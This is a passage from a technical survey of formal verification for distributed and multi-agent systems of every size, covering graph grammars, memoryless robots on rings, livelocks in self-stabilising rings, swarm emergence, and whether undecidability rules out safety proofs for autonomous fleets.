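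In *Reasoning about Reconfigurations of Distributed Systems* (2021), Ahrens, Bozga and colleagues developed rules for proofs of this kind. Their logic describes parts of a network separately, so a proof about adding one agent only needs to mention the agents and links involved. Recursive definitions describe networks of any size. For example, a chain is either a single agent or an agent linked to a shorter chain. Ahrens and colleagues used the rules to prove the correctness of systems that rearrange themselves as trees.

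A statement that stays true under all the agents' interactions is called havoc invariant. Ahrens and colleagues gave rules for proving havoc invariance by hand, and Bozga and colleagues tried to automate these proofs. They showed that havoc invariance is undecidable in general, but can be decided in doubly exponential time for a broad fragment of the logic.

Their algorithm constructs a description of every configuration that the agents can reach in one interaction from a configuration satisfying the statement, then checks whether that description implies the statement. Checking one interaction is enough, because a statement preserved by every single interaction is also preserved by any sequence of them. *Decision Problems in a Logic for Reasoning about Reconfigurable Distributed Systems* (2022) examines this kind of implication and whether a statement can be true at all.

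The algorithm therefore automates only one part of the proof. Someone still has to supply the reconfiguration program and suitable statements about its intermediate steps. But the completed proof covers networks of every size that the statements describe.

### Networks described by grammars

Many verification methods are built for one network shape, such as a ring. A graph grammar instead lets the designer describe a family of networks with rules for building larger networks from smaller ones. For example, a grammar for chains can have one rule for a short chain and another for adding an agent to the end of a chain.

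In *Counting Abstraction and Decidability for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks*, Bozga, Iosif and colleagues (2025) described families of networks using hyperedge-replacement grammars, which join smaller networks at a limited number of marked nodes. These grammars can describe chains, rings, stars, trees, and combinations such as a tree whose leaves form a ring. Given a grammar and the agents' programs, the problem is to decide whether some network in the family can reach or cover a configuration with given numbers of agents in certain local states.

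Both versions of the problem are undecidable, even for chains with only three types of agent. The full version of *Counting Abstraction for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* proves this using a controller with one chain of memory agents on each side. The grammar provides this structure, which the wireless agents had to build themselves.

Bozga and colleagues offer two ways around this result. The first is a counting abstraction that works for any grammar of this kind. It combines agents of the same type and reduces the infinite family of networks to a finite number of Petri nets, which allow every behaviour of the original networks and possibly more. If none of these nets can cover the error, every network in the family is safe. The researchers implemented this abstraction in a prototype and tested it on a range of examples.

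Because the nets allow additional behaviour, they can produce false alarms. Bozga and colleagues give an example with four agents, a, b, b′ and c, which are all off at first. Agents b and b′ have the same type. Agents a and b can switch on together, while c can switch on only if b′ switches off at the same moment. Since b′ is never on, c must stay off. But the abstraction counts b and b′ together, so it allows c to switch on once b is on. Giving b′ its own type removes the false alarm. The prototype does not yet make such changes automatically, so the designer has to find them.

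The second way is to restrict the agents instead of the network. In a pebble-passing system, each agent holds at most one pebble and can only pass it to a neighbour that has none or receive one from a neighbour. Coverability is then decidable for every family that these grammars can describe. The algorithm takes at most doubly exponential time, and the problem is PSPACE-hard.

If the target configuration specifies K agents in total, the algorithm only has to consider runs in which pebbles cross each agent at most K times. It can therefore summarise a part of the network by a finite amount of information about the pebbles entering and leaving it, and combine these summaries as the grammar builds larger networks. These agents can have many pebbles between them but no other memory, whereas the agents in a plain token ring share a single token but can have any number of internal states.

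Hyperedge-replacement grammars can't describe families of networks with unlimited numbers of dense connections, such as those in which every agent is linked to every other, or the layered networks of data centres. In Microsoft's Azure data centres, for example, every switch in one layer is linked to every switch in the next. *Verifying Parameterized Networks Specified by Vertex-Replacement Graph Grammars* (Iosif, Sangnier and Villani, 2025) considers a more expressive kind of grammar that can describe such families, and translates that grammar's networks into ones that the simpler grammars can describe.

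The translation replaces direct links with routes through additional nodes. Connecting every switch in one layer of 100 directly to every switch in another layer of 100 takes 10,000 links. If each layer instead has a relay node, and the two relays share a link, 201 links are enough. The translation preserves the answer to any reachability question about how many agents are in each local state. The translated problem is still undecidable in general, but the translation lets designers of dense networks use methods such as the counting abstraction to look for a proof.

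## Can swarms and self-organising systems be verified?

A swarm changes shape as its agents move, without an outside program deciding which agents can interact. Sifakis and Harel place such self-organising systems at the top of their classification. Researchers have mostly studied aspects of these systems separately, such as robots that position themselves relative to one another, rings that recover from faults, and swarms of unlimited size.

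### Robots without memory

In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues study a fixed number of robots on a ring with an unknown number of positions. The robots are anonymous, send no messages, remember nothing of their earlier moves and have no common sense of direction. Each robot repeatedly looks at where all the others are, computes a move from that, and then stays put or moves to a neighbouring position.

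A robot sees a list of distances. Suppose a ring has ten positions, with two robots at position 1 and one each at positions 4, 8 and 9. Looking clockwise, a robot at position 1 sees (3, 4, 1, 2, 0). The next robot is 3 steps away, the one after that is 4 steps further, and the final 0 stands for the robot that shares its position. Looking anticlockwise, the robot sees (2, 1, 4, 3, 0).

A protocol is a formula about such lists, built from sums, comparisons and remainders. The robot moves clockwise if the clockwise list satisfies the formula, and anticlockwise if the anticlockwise list does. A robot that sees the same list both ways cannot tell the directions apart, so if it moves, it may go either way.

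Sangnier and colleagues consider three kinds of timing. In the synchronous mode, all robots look and move together. In the semi-synchronous mode, any subset of them looks and moves together at each step. In the asynchronous mode, a robot may look, wait for any length of time while others move, and then move based on what it saw earlier.

The safety problem is to decide whether the robots always avoid certain bad configurations, such as collisions, on rings of every permitted size. They may start from any configuration that is not bad. Sangnier and colleagues proved this problem undecidable in the asynchronous mode and decidable in the other two.

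### Positions as memory

The undecidability proof uses 42 robots to simulate a two-counter machine. The robots have no memory, so their positions must store the machine's entire state. Thirty-three of them stand still in blocks of three, four, five, six, seven and eight neighbouring robots. Because the blocks differ in length, every robot can work out its place in the arrangement, even though they all follow the same rules.

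Single robots move in the gaps between the blocks. One robot's distance from the block beside it is the value of counter 1, and another's is the value of counter 2. A third robot's position gives the current instruction. Two more robots hold copies of the counter being changed and of the instruction. The copies are necessary because a robot does not remember that it has just moved one step, but it can see that its distance no longer matches the copy. Another two robots show which stage of the instruction the simulation has reached.

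The other two robots, here called L and R, have one free position between them. L may move towards R only when the arrangement represents the start of the program, with both counters at zero. R may move towards L only when the arrangement represents a halt.

To produce a collision, L looks at the starting configuration, decides to move, and then waits while the other robots simulate the program. If the program halts, R looks and moves into the free position. L then makes its delayed move and lands on R. If the program never halts, or the ring is too small for its counters, R never moves and no collision occurs. A collision is therefore possible on some ring if and only if the program halts.

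### When checking one step is enough

In the other two modes, robots never act on outdated views, which makes safety much easier to check. Suppose a run leads from a harmless configuration to a collision. The last configuration before the first collision is also harmless, so the robots could have started there. If a collision is possible at all, it is therefore possible in a single step.

An algorithm only has to check whether, for some ring size, a harmless configuration can lead to a bad one in a single step. This condition can be expressed as a formula of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication of variables, which is decidable. The safety problem is in co-NP.

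The argument fails for asynchronous robots because the configuration before the collision may include a robot with an outdated view. The robots can't start that way, since each must look before it first moves. An algorithm would have to find out whether some earlier history could have produced the outdated view.

Decidability also depends on letting the robots start in any configuration. Sangnier and colleagues note that safety is undecidable in all three modes if the designer specifies where the robots start. Fewer runs then need checking, but the verification algorithm must work out which configurations the robots can reach.

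Reachability means that, from every configuration, the robots can reach a goal such as gathering at one position. It is undecidable in every mode, even with a free start. The proof arranges 50 robots to simulate a machine with three counters, and the goal is any configuration that breaks this arrangement. If a counter outgrows its gap, the resulting collision breaks the arrangement, so the robots reach the goal. They can avoid the goal forever exactly if the machine can run forever with bounded counters, and whether it can is undecidable for the machines in the proof.

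Sangnier and colleagues found two classes of protocol for which asynchronous safety is decidable:

- **At most one robot can move.** In every configuration, the protocol tells at most one robot to move. A robot with an outdated view then never has a move left to complete, so all three modes reach the same configurations.
- **Pending moves stay valid.** Several robots may have a move at once. But after only some of them have moved, those robots must have no further move yet, no other robot may gain a move, and no robot may change direction. The asynchronous mode then reaches the same configurations as the semi-synchronous one.

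An algorithm can check whether a protocol belongs to either class. The protocol with 42 robots falls just outside the first class, because at the start of the program both L and the robot that begins the simulation have a move.

### What the robot experiments checked

Sangnier and colleagues tested the method on published algorithms for robots that must repeatedly visit every position of a ring without colliding. They generated the formulas with a prototype and gave them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

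Z3 proved that an algorithm for three robots causes no collisions on any ring with more than ten positions, in either the synchronous or semi-synchronous mode. It also found a bug that the researchers had added on purpose. The algorithm belongs to neither of the two decidable asynchronous classes, so the proof does not extend to robots that act on outdated views.

The other algorithm aims to use as many robots as possible, on a ring with five more positions than robots. Because this fixes the ring size for each number of robots, these checks mainly tested how well Z3 handles large formulas. Of the versions with 5 to 12 robots, only the one with 6 avoided collisions in the synchronous mode. The algorithm's designers already knew that it did not work with 5 robots, but the faults with 7 to 12 were new. These new faults may partly come from the translation into formulas, since the published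 rules were sometimes unclear.

For the same versions, Z3 could not determine within 15 minutes whether at most one robot can move at a time when there were 10 or more robots, or whether pending moves stay valid when there were 8 or more. The method also does not prove that the robots visit every position infinitely often, which is the purpose of the algorithm. Sangnier and colleagues suggest using the method to prove intermediate steps and having a person complete the proof.

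### Rings that must recover from any state

Self-stabilising systems can also start in any state, but checking single steps is not enough to verify them, because a livelock is an infinite run. Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer used a tiling problem to prove that verifying that one-way rings have no livelocks is undecidable. Detecting livelocks is Σ⁰₁-complete.

One of their test protocols shows how a livelock arises. The agents should all agree on one value, so each copies the value of the agent before it whenever the two differ. Three agents with the values 0, 0 and 1 can then go through this cycle:

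(0, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 1) → (0, 0, 1)

Every step follows the rule, but the agents never agree because a wave of ones and a wave of zeros keep moving round the ring.

In the proof, each action is a square tile. The left edge has the preceding agent's value, the top edge has the acting agent's current value, and the right and bottom edges both have the acting agent's new value. The next agent reads the value on the right edge, and the acting agent starts its next action with the value on the bottom edge.

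The agreement protocol has two tiles for the values 0 and 1. The first has 0 on top and 1 on the other three edges, and the second has these values swapped. A row of the first tile fits above a row of the second, which fits above another row of the first, so the two rows can repeat forever. This repeating pattern is the livelock.

Tiles can also show that a protocol has no livelock. For example, one protocol is meant to prevent neighbours from having values that add up to 2. Its rules are (0, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1), where (a, b, c) means "if the agent before has a and this agent has b, change b to c". No rule writes 0, so in a repeating pattern no tile can have 0 on its left or top edge. This excludes the first and third tiles. The second has 1 on its left edge and 2 on its right, so it can't be placed next to itself. No repeating pattern exists, so the protocol has no livelock in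 rings of any size.

### From arbitrary tiles to agents

The proof uses the periodic domino problem, which allows a different colour on each edge of a tile. An action's tile always has the same colour on its right and bottom edges, so Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer replace each original tile with a two-by-two block of action tiles.

Let t be an original tile with colour a on the left, b on top, c on the bottom and d on the right. The new tiles use H(x) for a colour x on the left or right edge of an original tile, V(x) for a colour x on the top or bottom edge, t itself as a colour, and $ as a filler.

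| Place in the block | Left edge: value of the agent before | Top edge: the agent's own value | Right and bottom edges: new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | H(a) | V(b) | t |
| Top right | t | $ | H(d) |
| Bottom left | $ | t | V(c) |
| Bottom right | V(c) | H(d) | $ |

The block fits together in only one way. The top-left tile has t on its right and bottom edges, and only one tile has t on its left edge and only one has t on its top edge. These two tiles determine the edges of the fourth. The outside of the block has the original colours a, b, c and d, with a $ next to each. Two blocks therefore fit together exactly when the original tiles do.

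Each row of the table is also a rule for an agent. Together, the rules produce a livelock in a ring of some size if and only if the original tiles can cover the plane in a repeating pattern. A pattern with m rows and n columns of action tiles, where m and n are both greater than one, gives a livelock in a ring of m × n agents. An algorithm that detected every livelock and always stopped would therefore solve the periodic domino problem.

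To extend the result to fair schedulers, Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer convert the protocol into one with a livelock in which only one agent can act at any moment. Each agent gets a second variable that holds its old value, and the agents take turns carrying out their parts of what was originally a simultaneous step. The scheduler has no choice to make, so no scheduling policy can end the livelock, and neither can communication delays.

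### A partial test for livelocks

*Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (Farahat, 2026) presents an algorithm that can often show that a protocol has no livelock in rings of any size. The algorithm pairs each action with an action of the previous agent and links two pairs if one can follow the other. A protocol with k actions has at most k² pairs. The algorithm then repeatedly removes any link that is not part of a loop or that requires behaviour from the previous agent that no remaining link represents. If no links remain, the protocol is free of livelocks in every ring. This part takes polynomial time.

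If some links remain, the second part of the algorithm follows each simple loop back from agent to agent. If the behaviour eventually repeats, the algorithm has found a livelock. If every simple loop leads to a dead end, the algorithm returns "inconclusive", because a longer loop made of several simple ones might still produce a livelock. Searching all such combinations could go on forever.

Farahat tested 4,349 protocols and reports a conclusive and correct result for each. The first part of the algorithm is described as sound and complete, but one of Farahat's examples shows that it is not complete. The example is a protocol with 54 actions, built from a set of 14 tiles that Jarkko Kari designed to cover the plane only without repetition. Kari's proof implies that the protocol has no livelock, but the first part still leaves 272 links, and more than 5,000 simple loops then lead to dead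 ends. Under the algorithm's rules, this outcome is inconclusive. The test is still useful because an empty result proves that no ring has a livelock.

### One robot on a grid

The robots of Sangnier and colleagues need elaborate formations because they have no memory, but a single robot with a little memory is enough. *Parameterised Verification of Autonomous Mobile-Agents in Static but Unknown Environments* (Rubin, 2015) studies finite-state robots that walk through a network of places without knowing its size. The network never changes, and the robots can sense some of its features, such as whether they have reached its boundary.

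Rubin showed that it is undecidable whether a single robot runs forever on every rectangular grid. The robot can simulate a two-counter machine, with its column as the value of counter 1 and its row as the value of counter 2. It steps east to add one to counter 1 and west to subtract one, and counter 1 is zero when the robot is at the western edge. Its finite memory only has to store the current instruction. If the robot runs out of room, it can keep running forever, so small grids cause no false halts.

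Two robots on a plain line are enough to make verification undecidable, with one robot's position replacing the column and the other's replacing the row. They only need to sense the ends of the line. Undecidability therefore does not require many agents, complicated terrain or any communication beyond seeing where the other robot is.

Verification is undecidable even for a single robot on a line if the robot can write on the places it visits, because the line can then serve as the tape of a Turing machine. This matters for swarms whose agents leave trails for one another.

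Rubin also found a large decidable case. For one robot that cannot change its surroundings, an algorithm can check many tasks on all lines, all rings or all trees with a fixed maximum number of branches. Examples are visiting every place and then stopping, returning to the start after visiting every place, and visiting every place infinitely often. The method works for any family of networks that a certain type of graph grammar can generate, which excludes grids.

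The method translates the robot's program into a logical formula about places and sets of places. The formula expresses that the robot can get from place x to place y while visiting exactly the places in a set X. A theorem by Bruno Courcelle then makes it possible to decide whether the required statement is true in every network of the family. With two robots, the formula would have to describe sets of pairs of places, which this logic cannot do.

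A simple example is a robot that leaves every junction by the exit after the one through which it arrived. This robot explores every tree, and Rubin notes that the method could prove this for any fixed maximum number of exits. However, the general method's running time can exceed any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Verifying that a deterministic robot explores such trees and then stops is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case, but no more.

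Aminof (2015) considers several robots that move asynchronously through partly known surroundings. Verification is also undecidable for these robots, but Sangnier and colleagues point out that the proof relies on the robots having memory, so it does not apply to the robots they study.

### Swarms of unlimited size

Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed methods for the opposite case, in which the number of robots is unlimited but each has finitely many local states. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), they build every agent from one template with asynchronous actions, which an agent performs alone, and synchronous actions, which all agents must perform together. For a class of these systems, they establish a cutoff size, so that model checking one system of that size covers any number of agents. They added the technique to MCMAS,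 a model checker for multi-agent systems.

Their properties can also refer to what an agent knows. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every configuration consistent with the agent's local state. This is useful for robots with imperfect sensors, which often cannot determine the exact situation.

In an example from Kouvaros and Lomuscio, a robot moves forward along a track and must stop in a target region, which is positions 2 to 4. Its sensor may be wrong by one position in either direction. The robot can meet the requirement by halting as soon as its sensor reads 3 or more. A robot that reads 3 must be at position 2 or beyond, and a robot at position 4 always reads at least 3, so it stops in time. With several robots, another property to check is whether a robot that has halted knows that every other robot is in the target region. Written out for 20 robots, this property has 380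 conditions, one for each ordered pair. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's logic expresses it as a single formula for any number of robots, and checking the formula for one pair is enough.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's next method, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015), counts robots instead of listing them. It represents swarms of every size with one abstract model, which can be much smaller than the model of a concrete swarm. The robots behave identically, each may run at its own speed, and any may become inactive while the others continue. The case study is the alpha algorithm, which keeps robots with short-range radios together by making a robot turn back when it has too few neighbours in range.

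### Emergence as a property of large swarms

Some properties should hold only once a swarm is large enough. Two ants cannot maintain a trail that a thousand can, and a failure with two does not make the design wrong. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, turns this idea into a decision problem. A property φ is emergent if it holds from some swarm size upward:

there is a t ∈ ℕ such that for all n ≥ t: S(n) ⊨ φ

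In the token ring that moved three units between its counters, for example, the property "the controller eventually halts" fails with one, two or three agents and holds with four or more, so it emerges at size 4. For the program that doubled a number 20 times, the same property emerges only at 1,048,577 agents.

These rings also show that emergence is undecidable in general. Halting emerges exactly when the simulated program halts, so deciding emergence would solve the halting problem. The opposite property, that the controller never halts, emerges exactly when the program runs forever, so no algorithm can confirm every case of emergence or every failure to emerge. Ordinary verification for all sizes is easier in one respect, because a single size that violates the property is enough to refute it. Such a size does not refute emergence, since the property may still hold at every larger size.

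Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a procedure for their model of swarms that always decides correctly whether a property is emergent. Such a procedure is possible if an algorithm can find a size beyond which all swarms have the same relevant properties. Checking one swarm of that size then shows whether the property is emergent, and checking smaller ones gives the exact size at which it emerges. They applied their procedure to the beta algorithm, a refinement of the alpha algorithm. In the beta algorithm, a robot that loses contact with a neighbour turns back if too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost neighbour.

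### Space, noise and different kinds of robot

These swarm models greatly simplify space. If a robot's position is part of its local state, finitely many local states allow only finitely many positions, so the area is bounded even though the number of robots is not. This does not matter in the track example, because the robots never go beyond position 4. Sangnier and colleagues let the ring grow but fix the number of robots. A search-and-rescue swarm might need a guarantee that holds for any number of robots in an area of any size.

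A template for identical robots also excludes differences in hardware, such as one robot with a weaker radio, unless the designer includes every variant in the template. The model can include sensor noise, but only as a set of possible readings without probabilities. The faulty sensor on the track, for example, may show any of three values. A property that fails only after a very unlikely series of readings therefore counts as false.

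Lomuscio and Edoardo Pirovano added probabilities to the agents. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018) gives algorithms that identify emergent properties with a time limit, and evaluates them on an ant-inspired algorithm for covering an area. Such a property might require the swarm to finish within 50 steps with a probability of at least 0.9.

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano observe that verification for swarms of every size is still undecidable with the logic PLTL, which combines probabilities with linear-time properties. Their counter abstraction is a partial procedure that can verify some swarms of arbitrary size but does not give an answer in every case.

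## Does undecidability mean that a particular system cannot be proved safe?

An undecidability result is about an infinite class of designs, but an engineer usually has to verify only one. Sifakis and Harel move from the class to the single system when they note that verification is undecidable for parametric systems, citing the survey by Bloem and colleagues, and conclude that "formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible".

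The argument needs two assumptions that they do not state. With these added, it runs as follows:

1. No algorithm can verify every parametric system, even if all components are finite-state.
2. Autonomous systems are at least as hard to verify as parametric ones, because their architecture can change in more ways. (Unstated.)
3. If no algorithm can verify every system in a class, nobody can verify any particular system in it. (Unstated.)
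4. Therefore, nobody can verify the global properties of an autonomous system.

The opening statement is a theorem, but only for some of the ways agents can communicate. The survey that Sifakis and Harel cite also covers classes of systems for which verification algorithms exist, such as rings that pass a plain token. The unstated assumptions are much more doubtful.

### One design and one proof

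Undecidability cannot apply to a single design and property, because the question has a fixed answer and either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is correct. Engineers still have to find out which answer is right, and a proof can show this even if no general algorithm exists.

The rings that simulate two-counter machines are a standard undecidable class, but some of them are easy to verify. Take the ring for this program:

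1. Add one to counter 1.
2. If counter 1 is zero, go to line 3. Otherwise go back to line 1.
3. Halt.

To prove that the controller never halts, we can use an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds initially, is preserved by every step and rules out the bad configurations. Here it has four parts:

- The controller is not in its halt state.
- If the controller is about to start line 2, some memory agent has a 1 for counter 1.
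- If the token is marked "done" during an addition, some memory agent has a 1.
- During a test, either the token is marked "done" or some agent that it has not yet reached has a 1.

A successful addition sets an agent's bit to 1, and the controller moves to line 2 only if the token returns marked "done". At least one agent therefore has a 1 when the test begins. The token changes to "done" when it reaches such an agent, so the controller goes back to line 1. If an addition fails, the controller enters its dead state. The controller therefore never reaches the halt state, and the proof does not depend on the number of agents.

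The global property that two agents never hold the token at once is even easier to prove, and it can be proved for every ring in the class. Each ring starts with one token, and each step either leaves the token where it is or passes it on. This proof works for all programs, including those for which nobody knows whether they halt.

Researchers have had similar success with the halting problem. In a 2011 editorial in *Communications of the ACM*, Moshe Vardi discussed Terminator, a tool that tries to prove that programs stop. The underlying method may run forever, but it can handle many real programs, and Terminator found subtle errors in Microsoft software. Vardi's explanation is that most real programs stop for fairly simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones.

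The same is plausible for fleets, since a designer who wants to prevent collisions normally has some reason to expect the rules to do so. This gives less reassurance about rules that a machine found by trial and error, which may work without anyone knowing why.

### Safe families without a proof

Undecidability limits people as well as automatic tools. No person, however clever, could prove every safe design safe.

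A proof system consists of rules for writing proofs and a program that checks, in finite time, whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. It is sound if every statement it proves is true. Suppose a sound system could prove the safety of every safe family. An algorithm could then confirm that any safe family is safe by checking all possible texts in order of length until it found a proof. But the token rings show that safety at every size is not semi-decidable, so no such algorithm exists. Therefore, for any sound proof system, there is a safe family that the system cannot prove safe.

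This also follows from Π⁰₁-completeness. The set of families with a safety proof is Σ⁰₁, because a family has a proof exactly when some text passes the proof check. The set of safe families is Π⁰₁-complete, so it is not Σ⁰₁, and the two sets must differ. Since the proof system is sound, every family with a proof is safe, so some safe families must have no proof.

For any sound and checkable proof system, there must be infinitely many safe families that it cannot prove safe. If there were only finitely many, one could add their safety to the proof system as axioms. The extended system would still be sound and checkable, but it would prove every safe family safe, which undecidability rules out.

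For a given sound proof system, it is possible to construct rings that are safe at every size but cannot be proved safe in that system. Let Q be a program that searches all texts for a proof, in that system, that the rings simulating Q are safe at every size, and halts if it finds one. (A standard technique lets a program work with its own text.) If such a proof existed, Q would find it and halt, so a large enough ring would reach the halt state and the proved statement would be false. A sound system has no proofs of false statements, so no such proof exists. Q therefore runs forever, and its rings are safe at every size.

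This argument is a proof that Q's rings are safe, but it assumes that the system is sound. A stronger system can include that assumption as an axiom and prove these rings safe, but the same construction then gives another safe family that the stronger system cannot prove safe. No sound system can therefore prove every safe family safe, but each safe family can be proved safe in some sound system.

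The limit applies to people as well as computers if their proofs must be checkable by machine. It probably does not affect a delivery fleet, whose rules are unlikely to encode a search for proofs about themselves. A more realistic concern is that a proof may exist but be very hard to find. For example, a ring of agents could search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and halt if it found any. The agents' template would be fairly small, and the ring would be safe at every size because no such numbers exist, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem.

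### Fleets of limited size

Any fleet that is actually built will have a finite number of agents. If it has at most N agents, each finite-state, model checking every size up to N determines whether it is safe. Bouajjani and Sifakis wrote in *Verification Methods for Finite Systems* that the undecidability limitation "breaks down" for finite-state systems, and that such models capture essential aspects of many safety-critical systems, including communication protocols and hardware.

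Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* presents an algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the graph of configurations. With 10 local states per agent, a fleet of 100 interchangeable agents has up to 4.3 trillion configurations, even if we record only how many agents are in each state. A program that examined a billion configurations a second would need about 71 minutes for 100 agents and about 91,000 years for 1,000 agents.

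In a ring, the agents' positions matter, so counting the agents is not enough. A ring of N agents whose token carries values can perform any computation that fits into N memory cells. Bounding N makes the problem decidable, but every known algorithm for predicting all such computations takes exponential time in the worst case.

Checking only the largest size is not enough either. With only two colours available, agents in a ring can all differ in colour from their neighbours if there are 100 agents, but not if there are 99. A fleet that can lose vehicles must be checked at every size it could shrink to.

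Proving a system safe at every size can take less computation than checking it at one large size. For agents with 10 local states that meet in pairs and have no controller, checking safety for fleets of every size takes at most 10 rounds of search.

A bounded check also leaves several things unproved:

- **Larger fleets.** The guarantee ends when an operator adds vehicle N + 1. The operator of a warehouse can enforce a limit, but no designer controls how many vehicles use a public road.
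- **Other unbounded quantities.** Limiting the number of agents does not limit the area, the messages waiting for delivery or the data that agents store. Even one finite-state robot can simulate a two-counter machine if the size of its grid is unknown.
- **The reason for safety.** An exhaustive search confirms that nothing goes wrong up to N, but may not explain why. It therefore gives the designer little help in predicting the effect of a change.

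Bounds are most useful where something physical enforces them. For example, an intersection can hold only a limited number of vehicles, so a designer could check all traffic situations up to that number. But the designer would still have to prove that vehicles elsewhere cannot affect the result.

### More change does not always mean more undecidability

The assumption that autonomous systems are at least as hard to verify as parametric ones seems to follow from Sifakis and Harel's classification, in which each kind of architecture extends the one before. If a class includes all parametric systems, an algorithm that could verify every system in the class could also verify every parametric system. No algorithm can do that, so verification is undecidable for the larger class too.

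However, this only works if the additional change is optional. When the links between wireless devices change arbitrarily, a program cannot keep them fixed, so networks with fixed links are not a special case. Checking whether a device can reach an error state is undecidable for fixed networks of unknown shape, but takes only polynomial time when the links change arbitrarily.

Above the static level, each kind of architecture has both undecidable and decidable cases. The decidable examples below concern safety.

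| Architecture | Undecidable | Decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Static | None, if all components are finite-state | All systems with finite-state components |
| Parametric | One-way ring whose token carries values | One-way ring with a plain token |
| Dynamic | Agents that extend a chain by creating neighbours | Anonymous agents that broadcast to all others and can be created or deleted |
| Mobile | One finite-state robot on grids of every size | Wireless devices whose links change arbitrarily |
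| Self-organising | Robots without memory that may act on outdated views | The same robots when they always act on current views, with a free choice of starting positions |

An engineer therefore cannot tell from the type of architecture alone whether a verification problem is decidable. Decidability depends more on the details of how agents communicate, move and observe one another.

### Reasons that do not depend on undecidability

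Sifakis and Harel have a stronger case than the inference suggests. They emphasise that self-organising systems combine changes over time, in space and in organisation. When a car joins a platoon, for example, the platoon gains a member, the car's position changes, and the car starts to follow different rules. Most positive results cover only some of these changes, and those for robots usually limit either the number of robots or the space. Even if verification is decidable for each kind of change separately, it may be undecidable for the combination.

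They also argue that adequate models are missing. A proof needs a precise statement of what the system should do. In 2018, Sifakis illustrated how hard this can be with a list of 28 abilities that a self-driving car should have. One is responding to citizens directing traffic after a crash. To verify this, someone would have to define which people count as directing traffic, which gestures they might use and what the car should do if two people disagree. Sifakis thought that breaking such requirements down into formal properties seemed insurmountable.

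Learned components make this even harder. Sifakis gives the example of a system that learns to distinguish cats from dogs without anyone specifying how they differ. Sifakis and Harel suggest "relative verification", proving the rest of the system correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. But they acknowledge that this first requires a definition of correctness for learned parts, which they expect to involve probabilities.

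These obstacles are serious, but they have little to do with the number of agents. A single car with a camera has the same problems, and they would remain even if every parameterised verification problem were decidable. They are also less permanent than an undecidability theorem, because researchers may develop better models. *A Framework for Proving the Self-organization of Dynamic Systems* (Anceaume, Défago and colleagues, 2010) defines several classes of self-organisation through safety and liveness properties, and applies them to the peer-to-peer networks CAN and Pastry. Computers exchanging well-defined messages are much easier to model than traffic, but the example shows that self-organisation itself does not prevent a precise specification.

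The same obstacles affect the simulation and testing that Sifakis and Harel recommend as an alternative. A tester needs to know what counts as a failure, and a simulator needs a model of the surroundings. Sifakis and Harel themselves say it is unclear how to define test coverage for autonomous systems. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that these systems operate in too many different situations for exhaustive testing to be the main way to verify them. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, pose significant challenges for testing as well as verification. Missing models are therefore a reason for caution about any kind of evidence, and do not by themselves favour testing over proof.

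### What others conclude from the same theorems

Many verification researchers respond to undecidability by narrowing the problem. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, for example, proves undecidability and then restricts the counters to make verification decidable. The resulting techniques can verify systems whose semaphores start at zero. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026) credits Apt and Kozen with the first undecidability result for parameterised systems, but also develops algorithms for a game in which one player does not know how many opponents there are. The algorithms find every position from which that player can win, regardless of the number of opponents.

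Others work on the undecidable problem itself and accept that their methods will sometimes fail. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) proves that its verification problem is undecidable and reduces it from any number of processes to a single system with finitely many counters. Engineers can then analyse that one system, though they are not guaranteed an answer. Ordinary model checking covers only one size at a time, so Zuck and Pnueli (2004), in *Model Checking and Abstraction to the Aid of Parameterized Systems*, explored fully automatic methods for all sizes. Because the problem is undecidable, no such method can succeed on every family of systems, but it may still succeed on the one an engineer cares about.

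Sifakis has drawn more moderate conclusions elsewhere. Bouajjani and Sifakis inferred from undecidability that general verification methods must be interactive and depend heavily on the user's skill, but proofs are still possible with such methods. In 2018, Sifakis described architectures as ways of combining any number of components so that the result has a desired property by construction. Sifakis and Harel also allow for this approach, and say that engineers can verify parts such as a collision avoidance system under suitable conditions. Sifakis later worked on such proofs for whole traffic systems, including in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024).

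No method can automatically verify every global property of every autonomous system, and any sound proof system will miss some safe designs. These limits do not make a proof infeasible for a particular fleet with precise rules and a precise safety property. For self-driving cars on public roads, Sifakis and Harel have good reason to doubt that anyone can yet verify the whole system, because adequate models and specifications are lacking. Apt and Kozen's theorem does not cause that lack or make it permanent.

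## How is safety proved for every number of agents in practice?

Most proofs of safety for every number of agents use an inductive invariant, as did the earlier proof that a ring's controller never halts. Such a proof involves checking one step at a time, and a step usually changes only one or two agents, so the number of other agents makes little difference. Finding the right invariant is the hard part.

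### Mutual exclusion in a ring of any size

Suppose n agents in a ring share a machine that only one of them may use at a time. Each agent is outside, waiting or critical, where "critical" means that it is using the machine. At the start, all agents are outside and one of them holds a token. Four kinds of step are possible:

- **Request:** An agent that is outside starts waiting.
- **Enter:** A waiting agent that holds the token becomes critical.
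- **Leave:** A critical agent goes back outside.
- **Pass:** An agent that holds the token and is not critical passes it to the next agent.

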